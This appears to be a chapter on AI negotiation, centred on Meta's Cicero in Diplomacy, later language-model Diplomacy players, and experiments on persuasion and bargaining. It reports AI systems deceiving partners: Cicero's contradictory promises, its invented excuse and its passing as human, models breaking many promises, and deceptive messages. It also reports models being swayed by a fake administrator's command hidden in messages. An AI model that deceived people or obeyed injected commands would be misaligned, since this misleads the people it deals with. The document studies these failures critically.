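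Indirect reciprocity became possible once players could also see how others treated each other. Societies then became productive and mostly cooperative, though players often gained from exploiting weaker members now and then, depending on the norms their society started with. Exploiters dominated some of the most productive societies. Public information helps a group recognise an aggressor, but it also reveals which players have no friends to defend them.

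Outside a game, people often learn about reputations from gossip. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites experiments in which people acted on third-party reports much as they would on what they had seen themselves, even when the reports were unreliable. It also describes language-model agents that sustained cooperation by reading each other's gossip before deciding whom to help. But reputation rules can fail when information is private and observers judge the same person differently.

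### Knowing whom to trust and still missing the deal

An accurate view of the others' characters helps an agent only if it acts on that view. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this with groups of five language-model agents negotiating over projects such as a drone delivery service. Each deal covered five issues with four options each and needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four were honest, and each had a private minimum that a deal had to meet. Between seven and ten of the 1,024 possible deals met all four minimums, so the honest agents could always have reached agreement without the saboteur.

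The same five agents played 20 games in a row. After each one, they scored how far they trusted the others, and these scores were all they carried into the next game. Sarker and colleagues tried three ways of forming them. In one, the agents counted good and bad observations of each partner, and a formula turned the counts into a score:

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

with older observations counting for less. In the second, the agents followed a fixed list of criteria, and in the third they chose their own.

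All three worked. By the fifth game, in groups with two hard bargainers, the agents ranked the saboteur below every honest partner in at least 82% of assessments. But the scores alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. In groups with one hard bargainer, agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast reached agreement in 45.5% of games without scores and 45% with scores based on their own criteria. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores when proposing and voting, the rate rose to 68.5%. The instructions alone did not account for the rise, since the same instructions produced a rate of 55.5% with random scores and 49% with every score fixed at 0.5.

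Sarker and colleagues call the lost deals the trust–agreement gap. It is the difference between the agreement rate a model achieves and the highest rate it could achieve with the same trust scores and the best possible instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, so experiments can only show the gap's minimum size. The researchers gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. In the clearest case, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66%, so better use of the same information would have prevented at least 47% of the failures.

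The agents mostly failed because they misjudged the effect of their own votes. A deal can survive one rejection, so a hard bargainer may think it safe to vote no and wait for something better. But if the saboteur is certain to vote no as well, the deal fails. In groups with two hard bargainers, this happened at least once in around 90% of the failed games played by Gemini-2.5-Flash with trust scores, and in up to 48% of those played by Grok. The agent that cast the deciding vote had usually identified the saboteur, but recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents wrongly reasoned that the saboteur's rejection had already doomed the deal and that their own vote no longer mattered.

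Gemini judged its partners more accurately than Grok but gained less from it. In 74–94% of its deciding votes against a deal, Gemini ignored or set aside its trust scores, often because it put its role as a hard bargainer first. The researchers had told the hard bargainers to hold out for more than their minimum, so some of these failures come from the instructions rather than an inability to reason about trust.

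Not all models have this problem to the same degree. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games without trust scores and almost never accepted a deal below its minimum, which left little room for trust scores to improve its results. The experiment also had no human participants. A person who votes no may be offended, confused or waiting for an apology, and an agent would have to work out which before deciding whether to make another offer.

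## How Cicero negotiated in the game of Diplomacy

The agents in the Junior High Game exchanged at most a few simple messages. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, negotiated in ordinary English with up to six people at once. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players need allies to make progress but can betray them at any time.

### The rules

Seven players each control one European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A unit can normally enter a defended region only if more units support the attack than the defence, so players seldom gain much territory without help. A unit can also support another player's unit, and much of the negotiation is about this support.

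Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then submits orders simultaneously, and players don't have to do what they said they would. A player who gains 18 centres wins and takes the whole score. In the league where Cicero played, games otherwise ended after eight game years, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centres.

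Suppose four players are left, with 10, 10, 7 and 7 centres. The two leaders each get about 34% of the score. If they work together and each take one centre from the weaker players, they get 39% each. If one then takes two centres from the other, the attacker gets 52% and the victim 25%. The shares always add up to 100%, so allies gain only at the expense of the other players. A later variant, Welfare Diplomacy, also rewards peaceful development.

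### Why neither self-play nor imitation was enough

Programs mastered chess and Go largely through self-play, in which they play huge numbers of games against copies of themselves. In a balanced two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains why this guarantee doesn't hold when players need partners. Copies of a program can settle on conventions that work well among themselves but that people don't share, just as drivers who learned to keep left would cause accidents where everyone else keeps right.

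In earlier research, programs that learned to negotiate through self-play drifted into language that people could not understand. One self-play algorithm reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it did poorly in games with several people, even when the players could not talk, because it didn't act as potential allies expected.

An alternative is to imitate people. Meta had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of them included conversations, with almost 13 million messages in total. But a program that only imitates these players is easy to fool. In one test position, such a model gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, though England had not agreed to this. The model then gave England an 85% chance of moving to Belgium. In the human games,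 players usually wrote such messages after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign that England would go.

### From predictions to a plan

Cicero combined imitation with planning. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes four steps: predicting what everyone will do, refining the prediction into a plan, writing several possible messages, and filtering out the bad ones.

Cicero predicted players' orders with a language model trained on games between people. The model estimated how likely each player was to choose each set of orders, based on the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations. Bakhtin and colleagues call these estimates the anchor policy, written τ.

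The planning step corrected the anchor for self-interest. It assumed that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over possible orders, that maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected share of the final score, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy departs from the human-like anchor, and λ sets the penalty for departing from it. For fixed behaviour by the others, the best policy gives each action a the probability

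πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score from that action. Since each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, an algorithm called piKL updates the policies repeatedly until they settle.

Suppose England's messages suggest a 20% chance that it will attack rather than keep a truce, and that attacking would raise its expected score by 2 percentage points, or 0.02. With λ at 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 21%. With λ at 0.01 it rises to 65%, and with λ at 0.001 an attack is almost certain. Cicero could not tell how calculating a particular player was, so it used six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3, which it adjusted to the position.

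The expected scores came from a model that the researchers trained through self-play, with the same kind of penalty to keep its play close to how humans play. The self-play games had no conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation.

Cicero ran the calculation separately with each of the other players because their conversations were private. If it was planning an attack on France with Germany, for example, its prediction of France's moves must not assume that France had heard about the plan. It then combined the predictions, allowing for deals that the others might have made among themselves, and chose the action that maximised

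uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) + 0.003 × log τᵢ(a)

The second term favoured orders that a person would be likely to give after the same conversations, but its weight was small. When the anchor rated one action a tenth as likely as another, Cicero still preferred the less likely action if its expected score was higher by more than 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points.

### From a plan to a message

Cicero based its messages on an plan called an intent, which consisted of the orders it planned for itself and the orders it sought from the recipient. To choose the recipient's orders, Cicero considered actions that the recipient seemed reasonably likely to take and that a person might plausibly discuss at that point, then picked the one that was best for Cicero. A proposal could therefore serve Cicero's interests, but the other player usually had to have some reason to accept it.

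A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, turned the intent into a message. To train it, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the orders they referred to. They couldn't rely on the orders players eventually gave, because people lie and change their minds. Instead, they trained a separate model to infer the orders from the conversation, leaving out the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. When labelling a message, they added fictional replies in which both players confirmed their orders, so that the model would predict the orders that would follow a firm agreement. On a small test set, its labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

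Cicero's messages changed with its intent. In one position, playing England, it asked France for support when it planned to take Belgium, and offered support when it planned to help France take Belgium. A message could fit the plan and still leave out the important part. When Cicero planned to send an army to Norway and a fleet towards Russia through the Barents Sea, it told Germany about both moves but asked Russia only whether it minded an army in Norway.

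Cicero then filtered the candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense and rejected about 53% of candidates in games with people. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test, it removed 65% of the 20 messages that contradicted the plan, and 24% of the others. A further filter predicted how the recipient would react to each message. When the choice could noticeably affect Cicero's score, this filter discarded the three worst of eight candidates, which helped Cicero avoid warning a player it was about to attack.

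### One exchange, from plan to orders

Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and its last plan before the deadline became its orders. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England, and both would do better to end it. Cicero asks, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and suggests that England could then concentrate on Russia while France deals with Italy. The researchers tried three replies from England.

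| England's reply | Cicero's assessment | Cicero's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | 85% chance that England withdraws | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it can't trust Cicero | About 90% chance that England attacks | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast |
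| Agrees to leave if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving both places would be too dangerous | Withdraw the fleet but keep armies on the coast |

In the first two cases, England's messages changed what Cicero expected and therefore what it did. In the third, the anchor alone might have led Cicero to accept the whole deal, since people often go along with such offers. Because of the planning step, Cicero agreed only to the part it could accept without serious harm to its own position.

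### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each turn allowed five minutes for negotiation, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in total. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The player ranked first averaged 35% over 11 games.

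Comparing Cicero with its opponents' average makes its lead look slightly larger than it was. The seven players' shares in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's 25.8% leaves the other six with an average of about 12.4%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

A high score also doesn't show that the negotiation helped. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often Cicero and another player successfully coordinated a supported move. Cicero averaged 2.6 per game, and the human players averaged 3.5. Cicero would have averaged 2.1 with the orders it had planned before anyone spoke each turn, so talking apparently helped a little.

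Simulated games were even harder to interpret. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32.0% when it could talk and 13.7% when it could not. Sending about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4%, but removing the intents and filters did not lower its score. The programs had learned from human games that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so almost any talk made them friendlier. Against six copies of Cicero, extra talk made little difference. Later tests with people examined the effects of Cicero's messages more closely, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concludes that Cicero won most games without mastering communication or persuasion.

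Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI. WebDiplomacy told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that an AI was in these particular games. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected disclosure to make the evaluation unfair. In an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it. After the study, the researchers told all participants and asked for permission to publish their conversations. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed the AI, though one player had voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game.

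The results may not apply to an agent that discloses that it is an AI, because people often treat an agent differently when they know it is a machine. The league also hid usernames during games, so a player who betrayed an ally could start the next game without a bad reputation. Cicero needed to keep its allies' trust for at most eight game years.

### Did Cicero lie?

Cicero's designers tried to make its messages true when it sent them, and describe it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, told Vice, in *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie, even when it openly announced its attacks, because a player who admits to attacking is easier to believe when promising not to. Cicero could still keep its plans to itself, but Goff said it usually answered direct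 questions honestly.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked through the published games, however, and found that Cicero had deceived other players. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England to keep troops out of an area and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

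In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the research team, posting as MetaAI_Official, had already answered the general charge that Cicero lied. The team, which could see Cicero's plans, said that its messages matched those plans when it sent them, but that it sometimes changed its moves later. They wrote that it did not intentionally lie, and Goff added that it had only ever "lied" by accident.

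Park and colleagues reject this explanation for the North Sea, because Cicero made its promise to England after arranging the attack with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the explanation is still technically possible. Cicero could have planned to attack England, then to defend it, and then to attack again, and each message could have matched its plan at the time. The essay argues that this is an absurd way to judge honesty, since nobody can rely on an intention that may change every few seconds.

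The 2022 paper suggests another possible cause. To keep up with the five-minute turns, Meta ran each of Cicero's conversations on a separate machine, and the machines planned independently. The one talking to England could therefore have been working from a different plan than the one talking to Germany. If so, Cicero may have made the two players incompatible promises without any single plan to trick England. Park and colleagues' evidence consists of messages, which are not enough to determine what each machine was planning.

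Cicero's design allowed it to break promises and mislead other players. It planned carefully only for the current turn and filled in its intended orders for later turns by imitating what people would probably do, so it could promise lasting peace without a careful plan to keep it. Even within a turn, it could choose orders that were less consistent with the conversation if they slightly raised its expected score. The model that estimated this score took the board and recent moves as input, but no messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The filter that predicted the recipient's reaction scored messages by their benefit to Cicero, without checking whether they were true.

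The story about the girlfriend doesn't fit either account, because it had nothing to do with Cicero's moves. The language model had learned from people who mentioned their private lives, and the researchers had tried to block made-up personal details with a list of about 100 words and phrases. The message was still false and may have helped Cicero pass as a person.

Park and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which an honest commitment must be sincere when a player makes it and the player must then keep it. The LessWrong essay objects that this would condemn somebody who has a good reason to change plans and says so in time. The objection seems right, but it doesn't help Cicero much, since the essay adds that Cicero never gave such a warning. Warning England would have spoiled the attack. A partner outside the game, such as a supplier waiting for an order, would need either a warning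 or an agent whose planning gives more weight to keeping its promises.

### Players built on general-purpose language models

Newer AI players have no separate planner. In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported that only three of the language models it tested could finish even a minimal Diplomacy task. By August, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reported general-purpose models playing whole games without special training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for each player. The same model judges the other players, writes the messages and chooses the orders. As with GPT-5.2 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, nothing forces its messages to match its orders.

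In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 in games without negotiation, but its lead almost disappeared in games with it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies. If that is right, a ranking by score would penalize o3 for keeping its allies.

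The researchers also had two copies of GPT-4o identify the promises that four models made in eight games each and judge whether the models kept them in their next orders. The table shows the share of promises each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
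| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Duffy and colleagues think the models kept promises that required little sacrifice and broke those that limited their freedom. Incompetence may explain part of this pattern, because a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting an ally requires a precise and legal order. Across the tested models, the game rejected 6–14% of orders, and errors were especially common in support orders. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact rates of broken promises are uncertain.

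These models were also easy to manipulate. In another experiment, a player whom everyone considered an enemy sent messages containing a fake administrator's command. These messages improved the recipients' attitude toward the sender in 31% of cases, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. All the recipients ran on Mistral-Small, so stronger models might resist better. Cicero's planner offered some protection against false messages because it checked whether a suggested move was worth making. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) builds on that idea by using a model from Cicero to flag proposals that are probably deceptive.

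Models' results in *Cooperate to Compete* suggest that they have improved a great deal since then. Duffy and colleagues had models play only against other models, so their results don't show how long a person would stay allied with a player that breaks a third or more of its promises.

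## Testing whether Cicero cooperated or only won

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (August 2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues set out to measure Cicero's conversations separately from its moves. They ran 24 new games between people and Cicero and compared what players planned before each negotiation, said during it and ordered afterwards.

Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Across all games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew in advance that they would face a bot, but not which opponents it controlled.

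Before each round of negotiation, people entered their planned orders. They labelled every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The games produced 27,665 messages, of which Cicero wrote 20,270. Cicero could not label its own lies, but its software logged the orders it intended.

### From sentences to orders

To check a promise automatically, a computer first has to work out which order a sentence refers to. The researchers used abstract meaning representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a diagram of who does what, and where. Annotators applied it to 8,878 utterances from earlier games between people. Half of these mentioned no move, and only 598 gave every detail, since players who can both see the board leave a lot unsaid. A parser trained on these examples scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators, up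 from 22.8 before training on any Diplomacy data.

With the moves extracted, the two definitions are short. Suppose player i says it will carry out order a, or agrees when someone else proposes it. If Fᵢ is the set of orders that i finally submits, i has broken a commitment when

a ∉ Fᵢ

Now suppose that i suggests order b to player j, and that Pⱼ is the set of orders j was planning before the negotiation. Player i has persuaded j when

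b ∈ Fⱼ and b ∉ Pⱼ

For example, England suggests that Germany move its fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany's final orders are to attack Norway instead, it has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany was already planning to go to Sweden, England gets no credit, even if England's reassurance kept Germany from changing its mind.

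Both definitions are crude. The formula counts a change of plans as a broken commitment even if the player had a good reason or sent a warning first. The persuasion measure can credit England with persuading Germany when Germany actually listened to Russia or thought of the move on its own.

The commitment measure also covers only promises about specific moves, but people often lie about alliances. In *Should I Trust You?*, members of the same group sorted the 842 messages that players marked as lies in twelve games without bots. Only 286 concerned moves, so even a perfect detector of lies about moves would miss about two-thirds of the lies.

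### Cicero against copies of itself

Wongkamjan and colleagues first tested whether Cicero needed language to do well against other copies of Cicero. In each of 180 games, three of the seven copies could send messages and four played in silence. The three talked normally in a third of the games. In another third, only messages about game actions got through. In the rest, these three sent random messages from old games, matched for the year and the countries involved.

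The country a copy of Cicero played affected its result far more than the type of messages exchanged. A copy playing France finished with 2.8 more supply centres than one playing Russia, the median country. In the best language condition, which let through only messages about game actions, a copy finished with 0.2 more centres than it did with random messages.

That ratio is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the language effect runs from −0.5 to 0.9 centres, so meaningful messages may have added nothing, or almost a third as much as playing France. Seven players share 34 centres, about five each on average, so an extra 0.9 would be a considerable gain. Copies of one program may also have little to explain to each other, as with the silent pairs of S# in the Block Dilemma.

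Coordination evidently helps programs win at Diplomacy, even if Cicero's conversations with its copies produced little of it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), the source of the idea of measuring broken commitments, tested other programs that exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. Programs that could agree on exact moves for the next turn, and had to keep to them, won up to 2.5 times as often as similar programs that could not communicate.

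When Kramár and colleagues made the contracts non-binding, programs that broke them won almost three times as often as programs that never did. This advantage disappeared for simple contract-breakers once most of the other programs retaliated. A program optimised to play against retaliators broke its agreements very rarely and still had a slight advantage. An expert player who helped develop Cicero similarly says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that each lie makes the other player less trusting, so lying only works if it is done sparingly.

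### Twenty wins in 24 games

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people. But it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was the stronger player, though by less than its 20 wins suggest.

Cicero finished with more supply centres than people did whichever country it played, even though people played France, the easiest country, 14 times and England only five. The gap was almost seven centres for Austria and only 0.2 for Italy, which the researchers say requires careful coordination.

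None of this shows how Cicero would have done against people if it had said less. The researchers planned to test this with five to ten more games in which Cicero could send only messages about moves. That is the right comparison, but ten games would be too few. If the restriction cut Cicero's true win rate from 83% to 60%, Cicero would still have about a one in six chance of winning at least eight of the ten games.

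The researchers also conclude that people could reliably tell which opponents were Cicero. They measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of bots a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But most opponents were bots, so if the researchers scored each player on finding bots, as seems likely, someone who accused every opponent would have averaged between 0.76 and 0.81. The final score is therefore weak evidence that people could tell the difference. Only 29% of survey responses agreed that the player could identify all the AIs.

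### Who persuaded whom

People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Sender | Persuading a person | Persuading Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The persuasion detector was fairly accurate. In a sample the researchers checked, 81% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 72% of the real ones. At the 8% rate, Cicero made about 560 attempts to persuade people and succeeded in 60, while people made about 180 attempts to persuade each other and succeeded in just under 40. Cicero changed people's orders more often because it had more seats and wrote more, but each of its attempts was half as likely to work as a person's.

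Poor arguments are only one possible reason. Cicero favoured suggestions that the recipient was already likely to accept. If the recipient was planning the suggested order anyway, the suggestion would count as a failed attempt or not at all, even if it helped the two players coordinate. Some people may also have resisted suggestions because they suspected a machine had made them.

Cicero was hard to persuade too. This protected it from bad advice, but players have little reason to negotiate with someone whose orders they can rarely change. In 52% of survey responses, players disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% when the question was about "other players".

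### Correcting the count of broken commitments

By the researchers' count, Cicero broke commitments to people half as often as people broke commitments to each other, but the detector used for this count made many mistakes. Experts read 4,792 messages, including the 39 it had flagged, and confirmed 20 of the flags. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 20/39, or 0.51. The experts also found eight cases it had missed, so its recall, the share of real cases it caught, was 20/28, or 0.71.

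Multiplying the number of flags by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed cases:

real cases ≈ flags × 0.51 / 0.71 ≈ flags × 0.72

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 25 (1.1%) |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 45 (0.9%) |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 38 (0.5%) |
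| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 55 (0.4%) |

The correction shrinks every count by the same proportion, so Cicero still looks about twice as reliable as people. But this assumes that the detector made the same kinds of mistakes with everyone. It may have done worse with human writing, since the parser sometimes turned a short reply such as "Sure" into a move that nobody had mentioned. If half the flags on Cicero's messages to people were right, but only a quarter of those on messages between people were, the difference would disappear.

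The experts' own labels suggest that the difference is real. The experts found 16 cases in 1,611 messages sent by people, a rate of 1.0%. If those messages belong to the same sample of 4,792, as seems likely, the experts found 12 cases in the 3,181 messages Cicero sent, a rate of 0.4%. Both rates come from very few cases.

All these rates are low partly because the researchers divided by all messages, and many messages contain no promise. The rates can't be compared with the much higher ones that Duffy and colleagues found for newer language models, because they divided by the number of promises. A comparison would require the number of promises Cicero made, which the 2024 paper does not give.

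### Suspected of lying twice as often

People marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They marked about 1,000 of Cicero's messages in total, while Cicero broke an estimated 38 commitments. Some of the remaining suspicions may have been justified, since Cicero could also mislead people about its alliances or invent facts. But people suspected Cicero about twice as often as they suspected each other, even though its measured reliability was higher.

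People were also poor at judging whether other people were lying. They suspected 162 messages from other people, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. Senders marked 45 messages as lies in total, so suspecting 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three.

People lied more often to Cicero than to each other, though the paper exaggerates the gap. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. The paper divides both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, a sixfold difference. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% for Cicero (273 of 5,151) and 2.0% for people (45 of 2,276), so people lied to Cicero at 2.7 times the rate they lied to each other.

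Players' own labels are not a perfect record of deception either. In a sample from four games, experts agreed with only three of the 75 lies that players had declared, and found 13 more that players had not labelled as lies. In one game, France promised Germany to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved in. France may have meant the promise when making it, and the experts could not know what a player privately believed.

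People may have distrusted Cicero for at least two reasons. First, its messages often made little sense. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." When a message doesn't fit the board, a player may take a mistake for a lie. Second, people knew a bot was playing and may have been on guard. *UNIDECOR* (2023), a collection of datasets on deception, reports that players labelled under 5% of messages as intended or perceived lies in Diplomacy games without bots. In the Cicero games, people suspected even each other more often, although the games differed in other ways too. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by telling some players that a particular opponent was human when it was Cicero, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did in the prisoner's dilemma.

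Cicero gained little trust by keeping its commitments. Only 17% of survey responses agreed that the AIs communicated transparently, compared with 45% for human players. To gain cooperation, an agent has to be reliable in a way its partners can recognise, for instance by reminding them what it promised last turn and what it then did.

### What a winning score rewards

Cicero's designers could learn little from its wins about how well it communicated, because good moves could make up for weak conversation. *Cooperate to Compete* tries to reduce this problem with a simpler game based on Risk, in which four players fight over 12 territories and can make non-binding deals. Negotiation clearly helped language models, which won 22.2% of games with it and 12.3% without it.

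Winning doesn't show that a player cooperated. When the researchers told the models to deceive others if necessary, their win rate rose to 32.7%, while the share of agreements they kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. Their opponents were other models, and people might have retaliated more. But a developer who trained an agent only to win this game could end up rewarding it for deceiving its partners.

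Players with similar scores can also treat their partners differently. People won 41.5% of their 82 games against models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions. Gemini kept 78% of its agreements, while people kept 65%. But Gemini also sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, judging by its private reasoning. The researchers had no comparable record of what people were thinking, so they could not calculate the same rate for people.

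### Stronger persuaders, and what persuasion leaves out

Newer models are more persuasive than Cicero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than AI, even after eight hours of coaching on how it had beaten them.

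In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, written at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Making many claims would probably help less in Diplomacy, where the recipient is a rival who has ten minutes to negotiate with everyone and loses territory by following bad advice.

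Persuading someone also differs from earning their cooperation, because persuasion succeeds when the other person does what the persuader wants, whether or not that person benefits. In the espresso machine example, the dealer's agent might persuade the café to pay $1,290 for early delivery. The café would gain $10 and the dealer $390. Under Wongkamjan and colleagues' definition, this would count the same as persuading the café to pay $1,100, which would leave each side $200 better off. The difference would matter later, when the café chooses a dealer for its next machine.

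The people in the 2026 experiments did not have to make that decision. They talked with strangers, usually for about ten to fifteen minutes, and had no future dealings to protect. They were also poor judges of honesty. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

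To measure cooperation in Diplomacy, researchers would need to know whether players gained by following another player's suggestion, and whether they listened to that player again. *Should I Trust You?* already provides a tool for measuring the gain. It uses Cicero's model of expected scores to estimate what the recipient of a proposal gains if the sender keeps their word, what the recipient loses if the sender doesn't, and what the sender gains if the recipient goes along. The researchers built this tool to catch lies, but they could use the same estimates to identify advice that helped both players.

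Some evidence on the second part comes from outside games. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

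Although the chatbot barely persuaded these users, it lost some of their goodwill. They were more likely than a control group to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Users did not report less trust in the chatbot. They also did not send noticeably fewer messages, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to keep talking to it.

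## People bargaining with language models over prices and contracts

People in the persuasion experiments had little to lose by going along with the AI, but in a negotiation over money, agreeing can be expensive, and people can refuse. Few studies have paid people to bargain directly with a language model. The newest model people faced in those studies was GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and much of the evidence comparing people with models comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

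### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in a laboratory in Osaka bargain over 100 points in each of ten rounds. One randomly chosen round determined payment, at 40 yen per point. A third of the participants bargained with each other, and the rest knowingly bargained with GPT-5.4.

The first player proposes a split. If the second player refuses, they make the next proposal, and if the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final one. If the second player refuses that too, both get nothing. Each refusal multiplies the first player's eventual payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

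Two players who cared only about their own points would reason backwards from the last stage, where the first player could claim all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. In the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60, since 60 × 0.6 = 36, and would keep 40, worth 16 after one delay. So the first player could open by offering 16, and the second would have no reason to refuse, but almost nobody offered so little.

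| | Two people | Person and GPT-5.4 | Person and GPT-5.4, with a person who might get its points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds without agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Person's average points when moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Person's average points when moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

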